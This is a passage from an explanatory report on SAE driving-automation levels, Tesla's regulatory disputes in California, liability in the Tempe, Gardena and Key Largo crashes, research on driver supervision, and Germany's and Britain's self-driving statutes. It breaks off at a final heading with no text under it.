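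The DMV told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering the classification, after federal investigations and videos of dangerous driving. That year it brought an advertising case instead, accusing Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". It also objected to Tesla's claim, in use since May 2021, that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

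The DMV's case depended on Tesla having classified its cars at the correct SAE level. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the complaint was that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared or since. Tesla did not dispute that. Its lawyer answered that the company had "clearly and consistently" told customers that the software needed supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

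Administrative judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found against Tesla in November. She proposed suspending its licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the sales licence.

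Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, that neither suspension would take effect.

So the DMV corrected the names without changing the classification, but this took more than three years, and Tesla did not lose a day of sales. Buyers who say the advertising misled them have also struggled to sue as a group. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California bring class actions over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The Level 2 label does not protect Tesla everywhere. A jury has found the company partly liable for a fatal crash, and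 Britain has made some misleading marketing of this kind a crime.

### The same company on both sides of the line

Tesla now also runs taxi services and classifies them differently in different places. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an employee sits in the driver's seat and supervises. Tesla (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, that all these rides use its Level 2 system and that the company lacked the permits for an autonomous service. Tesla operates the Bay Area service under the same kind of charter permit as a company with ordinary human drivers.

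The CPUC agrees that this is not an autonomous service. It said in 2025 that Tesla had neither obtained nor applied for approval to carry passengers autonomously, with or without a driver (ABC7 News, *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*), and its position was unchanged in early 2026 (The News Wheel, *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*). Tesla nevertheless advertised the service as using "Robotaxi technology". Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep Robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025) described the service as functionally the same as an Uber ride in a Tesla whose driver has switched on Full Self-Driving.

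Tesla launched what it describes as an autonomous service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. At first, an employee rode in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. By September 2026, Tesla claimed a million miles of unsupervised driving, compared with about 200 million for its rival Waymo, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

Federal reporting rules treat Tesla's Austin cars the same whether or not the monitor is on board. Both kinds have an automated driving system, and Tesla has reported crashes in Austin under that category. Nevada has approved Tesla for up to 5,000 "fully autonomous vehicles" around Las Vegas in the first year of its permit (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026).

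Under J3016, a Tesla with an employee on board counts as driver assistance in San Francisco and as automated driving in Austin, although the software is closely related. The San Francisco employee is the driver, and Tesla says its system there is designed to need one. The Austin employee was a safety monitor for a system designed to operate without a driver.

Tesla has used the distinction to its advantage in California. A power cut on 20 December 2025 left many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in San Francisco's streets because they requested more help from remote staff than Waymo could supply. Tesla pointed out to the CPUC that its cars had finished every ride. It credited its software's training but acknowledged that a driver could have taken over at any time, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the software would have performed alone.

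Waymo wanted the CPUC to regulate Level 2 taxis more closely. It proposed requiring companies to get passengers' consent before using a Level 2 system, and barring them from calling the service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla replied in February 2026 that existing advertising law was enough and that rules on names would exceed the CPUC's authority over autonomous vehicles. It also argued that the consent rule would contradict J3016, under which the driver decides when to engage a Level 2 system.

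The standard does not support that last argument. J3016 describes how the driver and the system divide the work, not whether a taxi driver may ignore the passenger's wishes. Tesla had a stronger argument that Level 2 cars fall outside the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle. The ride-hailing company Lyft agreed, and Tesla noted that a carmakers' association and San Francisco's airport also wanted Level 2 cars to remain available for passenger service.

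Tesla cannot use the Level 2 category for its Cybercab, a taxi built without a steering wheel or pedals, because nobody on board could drive it. The Cybercab's difficulty is with a different set of federal rules, the vehicle safety standards that assume a human driver. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, obtained an exemption from them in the summer of 2026. Tesla put Cybercabs on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process, and NHTSA opened an investigation, according to *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026).

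### Whether makers can choose their category

Critics of the levels object that a maker can choose the less regulated category by requiring supervision. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen have argued that Tesla did this, and that its city-streets feature was a Level 4 prototype because of the company's stated ambitions for it. The maker avoids the permit and most of the disclosure, while the customer does a test driver's work without the training. The customer may also do that work badly. MacRae and Khan's collection includes the familiar paradox that the better an automated system is, the less attention its operator is likely to pay.

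Carmakers have concentrated on systems just below Level 3. The industry uses the unofficial term "Level 2+" for systems that do nearly all of the driving but still need a driver to supervise. A Huawei executive promised customers an experience of "L2.9999". In 2023 S&P forecast that Level 2+ systems would have fifteen times the share of Level 3 systems by the end of the decade.

Avoiding regulation only partly explains Level 2+. Carlson thought the main reason was an engineering problem. Research suggests that there may be no reasonable length of warning that lets an inattentive person take over safely in difficult traffic. A company that believes this has good reason to stay out of Level 3 regardless of the law. Carlson also reported that some carmakers had Level 3 systems ready but were holding them back because most countries had not clarified who would be liable. That is closer to what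 the critics describe, although these companies did not yet know what duty they were avoiding.

The best defence of a test based on design intent is that makers can find out in advance which permits they need, because they know before they sell a car what job they have designed the driver to do. If the category depended on how well the software drove, an update that improved it could turn a customer's car into an unlicensed autonomous vehicle. Under a test based on how drivers behaved, a driver could change the car's legal status by falling asleep at the wheel.

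But the defence assumes that a maker has one intention and states it honestly. Tesla has said for years that it wants its customers' cars to drive themselves. If the software those customers now supervise is an unfinished version of what runs in Austin, California's phrase "designed with the goal of" and NHTSA's rule on prototypes could both be read to cover it. Tesla can answer that the supervised product is a finished Level 2 system, as it told the DMV in 2020.

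Neither agency appears to have adopted the broader reading, probably because every Tesla owner in California who used the feature would then be testing an autonomous vehicle, which the DMV's rules allow only people working for the manufacturer to do. The DMV would have to take the feature away from its users or rewrite its rules. The classification has become hard to change partly because so many people relied on it when they bought their cars.

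### Proposals to replace the levels

Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems, has proposed categories to show drivers what they must do. MacRae and Khan's collection lists them as eyes on and hands on, eyes on and hands off, eyes off and hands off, and no driver. In the last two, the car must be able to stop safely at the side of the road if the system fails.

These names would be much clearer to a buyer than "Level 2" or "Level 3", and they would make it harder to sell a car that needs watching under a name that suggests it does not. But makers would still choose their own category. A company could label a car "eyes on" as easily as it now labels it Level 2, and for the same reasons.

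Another approach is to keep the levels and add performance requirements. United Nations Regulation R157 does this for automated lane keeping, one type of Level 3 system. Federal officials in the United States are now planning broader requirements. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* announced the strategy published on 3 September, in which officials promise the first federal standards for automated vehicle "competency".

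Congress has been slower. The House passed a general bill on automated cars, the SELF DRIVE Act, in 2017, but the Senate never did. House members have since reused the name for a new bill, but no general statute appears to have become law by early December 2026. Narrower bills are also pending. One, which Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced in July, would set national standards to keep autonomous cars from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

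For now, states decide which companies may run automated cars on their roads, and NHTSA collects crash reports. Competency standards would fill the largest gap in J3016 by testing how well a car drives. But if they cover only automated driving systems, a maker could still avoid them by designing its car to need a supervising driver.

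## Who pays when a partly automated car crashes

A Level 2 car falls outside California's permit system, but American courts have not let the Level 2 label decide who pays after a crash. If they had, carmakers would rarely owe anything, because the driver is supposed to be supervising. In Key Largo, Florida, a car with only driver assistance killed a pedestrian, and a jury ordered the maker to pay $243 million. In Tempe, Arizona, the only person convicted after a car killed a pedestrian was the employee sitting in it, even though the car had an automated driving system.

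This is partly because criminal and civil cases work differently. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant behaved culpably, and the verdict is guilty or not guilty. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, and the damages go to the victims.

### Tempe: a test driver in a self-driving car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was using a prototype automated driving system, and Newsday (2023) called the crash the first fatal one involving a "fully autonomous car". Rafaela Vasquez, alone behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. Prosecutors said she was streaming a TV show on her phone, according to FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*.

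The NTSB decided that the main cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, Motor Authority reported. In its 2019 report, the NTSB also found several problems at Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and some months before the crash it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

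Uber settled with Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney concluded that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. Prosecutors later charged its employee, Vasquez, with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead and received three years' supervised probation. ABC15 reported that the offence would become a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

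The car's category had little effect on either result. Prosecutors asked whether somebody had behaved recklessly, which is much easier to prove against a person looking at a phone than against a company where different people chose the software, the brakes and the size of the crew.

### Gardena: a customer using Autopilot

On 29 December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, a suburb of Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so Riad was supposed to watch for the light and brake. A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors showed a hand on the steering wheel but nobody had used the brakes in the six minutes before the crash.

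Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. This was apparently the first felony case in the United States against a driver using a widely sold partly automated driving system. He pleaded no contest, received two years' probation in 2023 and had to pay $23,000 in restitution. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, although the victims' families sued it.

The driver in the Gardena case and Vasquez both received probation, although their cars' software was classified differently. Both were in the driver's seat with a duty to watch, and that seems to have mattered to prosecutors far more than the type of software.

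### Key Largo: the case against Tesla

George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road near Key Largo, after dark on 25 April 2019. Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 miles per hour there, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 while the car kept steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

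The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or brake. Both sides agreed that Autopilot was Level 2. McGee accepted that he, not the car, was responsible for noticing the stop sign, and he had told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He settled separately with Angulo and with Benavides Leon's family, so Tesla was the only defendant when the case reached a jury in Miami in the summer of 2025.

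Florida courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, the jury asks whether the product met ordinary buyers' expectations of safety, both in its intended use and in other uses that the maker could reasonably have foreseen. Under the risk-utility test, it asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether the product was not reasonably safe without it. Neither test uses SAE levels. A driver who ignores the manual may still be using the car in a foreseeable way, so the maker cannot win just by showing that the driver disobeyed it.

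The plaintiffs proposed three changes to the design:

- Limit where Autopilot works. The owner's manual reserved its steering feature for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road.
- Monitor the driver better. The car checked for hands on the wheel, while a camera could have checked where McGee was looking. In three months Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on. On the fatal trip he was one warning chime from another lockout.
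- Brake for hazards outside the car's lane, such as the parked Tahoe.

The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Tesla had given many warnings, including a message to keep hands on the wheel each time a driver switched on the automatic steering. The plaintiffs argued more convincingly that Tesla had undercut these warnings. Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and NHTSA later concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

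The evidence that any of this misled McGee is mixed. He knew the car was not self-driving, and he said that public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had not affected his decision to buy it. But he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle when it was on Autopilot. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, admitted that she had no data showing that the name confused Tesla's customers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

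Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, she held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could activate it on roads it was not designed to handle. Those roads were outside its operational design domain, a term that engineers use to classify driving systems and that here became a standard for judging whether one was defective.

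### The accelerator defence

Tesla answered that McGee alone caused the crash. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. Tesla (2025) argued in its motion to overturn the verdict that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Automatic brakes of the time reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and a car that also braked for objects beside the road would sometimes brake for nothing and risk being hit from behind. In a statement after the verdict, which MarketBeat quoted, the company added that McGee had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day.

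This reply is strong against the claim about braking but weaker against the other two, because a driver who cannot use Autopilot on a road, or who has lost it for the day, has to steer and may hesitate to reach for a phone. But the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he might have dropped the phone and crashed anyway. The plaintiffs' best evidence was about the lockouts. Cummings thought the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day.

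Tesla also used the Level 2 label as a defence. It relied on SAE's view that the driver decides when to use a Level 2 feature, as it later did against Waymo's proposed consent rule. It argued that restricting the feature to certain roads would have gone against the industry's approach. SAE does not forbid such a restriction, so the argument is stronger as evidence of what was normal in 2019, which a Florida jury must consider. According to Tesla, more than 70 models then had driver assistance, and only one, the Cadillac CT6, limited it by location. Four had cameras watching the driver.

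### How $129 million became $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages, which make up for a loss, at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's family. It also imposed punitive damages, which punish the defendant, on Tesla alone.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| McGee's share of the harm | 67% of $129 million | $86.43 million |
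| Tesla's share of the harm | 33% of $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | Tesla only | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $42.57 million + $200 million | $242.57 million |

McGee does not have to pay his share under the judgment because he was not a defendant, as Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) noted. Tesla does not have to pay it either.

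The driver's share of responsibility therefore reduced the compensatory damages Tesla owed by two-thirds but did not reduce the punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of the total. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million and Tesla refused. Without the punitive damages, refusing would have saved Tesla money.

It is hard to tell how much of the punishment was for the car's design. The plaintiffs' forensic expert had recovered crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having, and Cummings said in an interview that she thought the jury was punishing a cover-up. Tesla denies that there was one, and points out that the judge found no bad faith and ruled the matter irrelevant to punitive damages, but only after the jury had heard about it. If Cummings is right, carmakers should be careful about assuming that a weak driver-monitoring system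 alone would cost them $243 million.

It also mattered that the victims were outside the Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, while Benavides Leon was a bystander. Two California juries had cleared Tesla in Autopilot trials in 2023, and in both cases the people suing had been in the Tesla. A jury can hold a driver, and perhaps a passenger, to the terms on which the driver used the system, but nobody had asked the couple on Card Sound Road to accept those terms.

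Tesla asked Judge Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages awarded. Tesla says the cap should be based only on its own $42.57 million share of the compensatory damages, which would limit the punitive award to $127.71 million and Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the jury's $200 million punitive award is well under it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom refused the whole request in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

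Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to set the verdict aside or at least apply the lower cap, according to Electrek. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver assistance systems stalled in March. Tesla has avoided at least one other trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

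### How well people supervise a car

A Level 2 driver may have to supervise for hours. Experiments suggest that many people cannot do this reliably, even when they try.

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track. The participants supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automated car did not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. They apparently expected the car to deal with it. This is a problem for any monitoring system, including the cameras that the plaintiffs wanted in McGee's Tesla, because a camera can check where a driver is looking but not what the driver expects.

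Drivers seem to supervise automation less closely as they get used to it. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, lent cars to 20 people for a month and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. With the system on, these ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the start. The sample is small, but the study recorded ordinary driving on public roads.

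The most encouraging evidence comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), for which Fridman and colleagues put cameras in 21 Tesla owners' cars and recorded about 112,000 miles on Autopilot. The drivers generally stayed alert enough to take over when the system got into difficulty. They were early buyers, who may have been unusually interested in how the system worked. The researchers also suggested that the owners had learned from Autopilot's frequent mistakes where it would fail. If so, the result is compatible with the test-track one, where the car had made no mistakes for half an hour, and it supports the paradoxical claim that supervision gets worse as the software improves.

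Federal investigators found the same weakness in real crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not ensure that drivers paid attention to the road, and that in many crashes the driver had braked or swerved late or not at all. These findings show that inattention was foreseeable, although an investigation of crashes cannot show how often drivers supervise successfully. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. Tesla did not respond. NHTSA's findings came years after McGee's crash, as Tesla points out, but the NTSB's recommendations came before it.

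### Blaming the nearest human

Vasquez's case is an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the system and the company behind it, by taking the blame for a failure that the operator had only limited control over. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, she argues, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and gave less weight to the design of the systems they were trying to manage.

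The Tempe crash fits this description. Uber made all the design and staffing decisions, and Vasquez decided only whether to watch the road, but she alone faced charges. Cummings similarly complained that Tesla had dodged responsibility because "the driver was the scapegoat".

It is much harder to describe McGee as a scapegoat. He was pressing the accelerator, he drove that road regularly, and he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Even the plaintiffs agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash.

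His case also shows why many people want drivers to stay responsible. The driver is the only person there who can brake, and the threat of liability or prosecution gives him a reason to keep watching. The risk of dying in a crash is presumably a stronger reason, but it does not always keep drivers attentive. Business groups also argue that making manufacturers liable would hurt innovation. In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that manufacturers will abandon safety features if they have to pay whenever a reckless driver misuses one. It also argues that nobody needs a warning that distracted driving is dangerous.

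The warning about innovation is only a prediction, and liability can also encourage safety features. A carmaker that expects to pay for foreseeable inattention has a reason to install a driver-monitoring camera or prevent the system from being used on unsuitable roads. The argument about obvious danger covers only part of the risk. Everyone knows that looking for a phone while driving is dangerous, but it is less obvious that half an hour of faultless automated driving can leave a person staring at an obstacle without braking.

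The two positions conflict less than they appear to in civil cases, where a court can accept Elish's argument and still hold a careless driver responsible alongside the maker. The Miami jury blamed McGee for not looking and also held Tesla responsible for its product. Tesla's 33% share is debatable because the evidence on causation was weak, but dividing the blame was sensible. Criminal courts cannot split a conviction in the same way. Unless prosecutors can also prove a crime by the company, the person in the driver's seat is likely to be the only one convicted.

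Civil suits are slow, however. More than seven years after the crash on Card Sound Road, the courts have not finally decided what Tesla owes. A legislature could resolve more of this in advance by naming the responsible party in a statute, for instance by giving the user immunity while an approved system is driving.

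## Germany and Britain: defining self-driving by who is responsible

Germany and Britain have both passed statutes that specify in advance who is responsible. Each statute describes a situation, such as a car driving itself on an approved road, and assigns someone duties in it. Neither uses the SAE levels. In Germany, a person who lets the car drive may look away from the road but is still the driver. In Britain, responsibility for how the car drives will pass from that person to a company the government has vetted.

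### Germany's driver and technical supervisor

Until 2016, a car that let its driver do something else while it drove was probably illegal in Germany. According to a research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament, two legal changes allowed such cars. An amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic took effect for Germany in March 2016, and new sections 1a and 1b of its Road Traffic Act followed in June 2017. These sections allow "highly or fully automated" driving functions, which must give the driver enough warning before handing back control.

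The person who switches on such a function counts as the driver even while the car steers itself. The driver may turn to other things but must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. They must take over when the car prompts them to, or when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the function no longer apply.

What counts as obvious is unclear. Members of the Bundesrat, parliament's upper house, mentioned important road signs and bad weather, according to *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by Britain's official law reform bodies, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission. Heavy rain on the windscreen seems a fair example, but a road sign does not, because a driver who is answering email may never see it. The rule lets drivers stop watching but still holds them responsible for some things they would notice only if they were watching.

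Mercedes was the first company to get approval for a system of this kind under UN rules. In December 2021 the German authorities approved its Drive Pilot, which SAE would call Level 3, for congested traffic on suitable stretches of motorway. The UN rules then allowed such systems only up to 60 kilometres per hour.

In 2021 the German parliament added a separate category for cars with no driver. According to the text published by the justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz), a car has an "autonomous driving function" if it can drive itself within a defined operating area, meaning particular public roads. A "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person, can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres the car proposes. Either the car or the supervisor can trigger a "minimal risk condition", which the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes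 und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) defines as a halt in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.

The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously, so the job is closer to that of a flight coordinator under the FAA's proposed drone rules than to that of Uber's test driver in Tempe. But German law gives the role to an individual, while the FAA would hold the company responsible first.

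The rules on who pays are simpler. A 2026 research paper for the Bundestag describes a system that mostly predates automated cars. The keeper, usually the owner, is strictly liable for harm the car causes, so the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A driver is liable only if at fault. The keeper's compulsory insurance normally pays the claim, and since 2021 it must also cover the technical supervisor. If the software was defective, the insurer can try to recover the money from the maker under product liability law.

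A pedestrian hit by a German car can therefore claim compensation without finding out whether a person or the software was driving. This makes the vagueness of "obvious circumstances" less serious than it would be in Florida, where the jury had to apportion blame to determine what Tesla owed. The vagueness still matters to a driver who faces prosecution.

### Why the Law Commissions rejected the SAE levels

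In 2018, the British government asked the two Law Commissions to review British law on self-driving. After three consultations and more than 350 meetings, they recommended a legal test that was not tied to any SAE level, mainly because a level records what the designer intended. J3016 itself states that no complete set of tests can verify a feature's level. That is acceptable in an engineering vocabulary, but the commissions wanted to free people from criminal liability, which required someone to check that the car could drive itself.

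They also found the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 too blurred to use. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help, but under J3016 stopping in the current lane can be enough, and some Level 3 systems can do that too.

The commissions also complained that too much is expected of Level 3 users. Under J3016, a Level 3 user is expected to notice an evident failure, such as a burst tyre, and steer the car to the shoulder. They pointed out that even attentive drivers often panic and brake hard when a tyre bursts. In the United States, 612 people died in crashes involving tyre blowouts in 2019.

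The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wrote that "humans either pay attention or they do not", and they wanted the law to separate self-driving from other driving at the same point. When a car is driving itself, the user would have to respond only to a clear and timely demand from the car. The commissions therefore rejected Germany's "obvious circumstances" rule, along with French and Australian rules that expect the user to react to emergency vehicles. A user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. The commissions also feared that legislators would add whatever the software could not handle to the list of things users must react to. Users could then be blamed for the software's failures, which is much the same worry as Elish's moral crumple zone.

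A carmakers' association warned against taking the principle too far, giving the example of a small fire inside the car. The commissions agreed that the user should deal with a fire, but said that doing so was not part of driving.

The German and British definitions do not help drivers whose systems fall short of self-driving. In Britain, a driver using a Level 2 system remains fully responsible, however hard it is to supervise the system for long.

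### The self-driving test

Parliament adopted most of the commissions' scheme in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under section 1, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if it meets two conditions:

- Somebody designed or adapted it with the intention that one of its features would let it travel autonomously.
- It can actually do so, safely and legally.

A car travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. The government judges whether a car meets this test in particular places and conditions, so a car might pass on motorways but fail in towns. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* points out that features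 that let drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road should fail the test everywhere.

The first condition is close to SAE's design intent, and the second adds the check on performance that J3016 lacks. But the wording about monitoring resembles the California definition that Uber exploited in 2016. It should be much harder to exploit in Britain, because the transport secretary, rather than the maker, applies the test before the car gets its legal status. A company might also want that status, unlike California's permit requirement, because it frees customers from liability for the driving.

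The test also does not have to be repeated on every journey. A user who watches the road for the whole journey still has the Act's protection, because that protection depends on whether an authorised feature is engaged. A public register lists the authorisation, and the car's records should show whether the feature was on.

A maker can still avoid the category by requiring the customer to supervise the car, as Tesla does in California. The customer is then an ordinary driver with no immunity, and the maker is not allowed to call the car self-driving.

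### Who answers for the car

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer that applied for the authorisation. This entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and it has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. A single traffic infraction by the car gives the government grounds to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Regulators will also be able to fine the company or order it to fix a problem, and misleading them about safety can be a crime, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025).

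Some features will need a person in the car who can take over. Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the "user-in-charge" while the feature is engaged. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, even if it speeds, runs a red light or drives dangerously. This protection can continue briefly after the handover, because the user is not guilty of an offence if the car returned control too late for a careful and competent driver to avoid it.

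For other purposes the user-in-charge is still the driver. The person must be licensed, sober, awake and in the driving seat, and remains responsible for tolls and for where the car is parked. A user who engages the feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state commits an offence. Anyone who tampers with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions loses the immunity. The Department for Transport says users may watch the car's built-in screen, which will switch off when they need to take over, but may not use a phone.

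Other features will work without anyone in the car. Any people aboard are then passengers, and a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with any problems. The operator can be the company that answers for the car's authorisation and, unlike Germany's technical supervisor, does not have to be an individual. It is a crime to use a car with nobody in a position to control it unless the car has an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or up to life if the car kills someone. Taxi services face further conditions. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for allowing them, including congestion, accessibility and passenger safety.

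### A failed handover on the motorway

Suppose a car with an authorised motorway feature is travelling at 70 miles per hour while its user watches a film on the built-in screen. The car reaches roadworks that it cannot handle and issues a "transition demand", which is a warning that the user must take control within a set time, say ten seconds. The user does not respond, and the car crashes. Who answers for it depends on when and why:

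| When the offence occurs | The user | The self-driving entity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | Immune from driving offences | Answers to the regulator for how the car drove |
| During the ten seconds | Still immune | Still answers, because the car must keep driving safely and legally |
| After the ten seconds, although the car copes safely with the lack of response | No longer immune, so prosecutors can charge the user as a driver | Has met this duty, though the regulator may look for other faults |
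| After the ten seconds, because the car fails to cope safely | Immune again for that failure | Answers for breaching its authorisation requirements |

The last two rows are the most likely to be disputed. The Law Commissions expected a car whose user does not respond to come at least to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. If a lorry then hits the stationary car, the regulator might accept that the car coped safely, and the user could face a charge of careless or dangerous driving. The prosecution would have to rely on the user's own decision to keep watching a film, because it could not simply treat everything the car did as the user's act.

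If the car instead swerved into the next lane, the user could rely on its failure to cope as a defence. Once the user has produced enough evidence to raise this defence, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

People injured in the crash would not have to wait for any of this. Under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays for harm the car causes while driving itself, without proof of fault, and can then claim against the company responsible. If a court decided that the car had stopped driving itself after the ten seconds, the victims could bring an ordinary claim against the user, which compulsory insurance also covers. An insured user would have more to lose, because the 2018 Act also covers their own injuries.

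The car's data would be important evidence. UN rules for automated lane keeping require a recorder that logs when the system switches on, switches off or issues a transition demand. As the rules stood in 2022, the recorder did not have to log the car's location, and it might miss a collision with a pedestrian. The Law Commissions recommended that Britain require location data because it could otherwise be hard to show that the car was on a road where its authorisation applied.

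The British Act would not have helped the drivers in the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, because both were supposed to be monitoring their cars.

### Words that carmakers may not use

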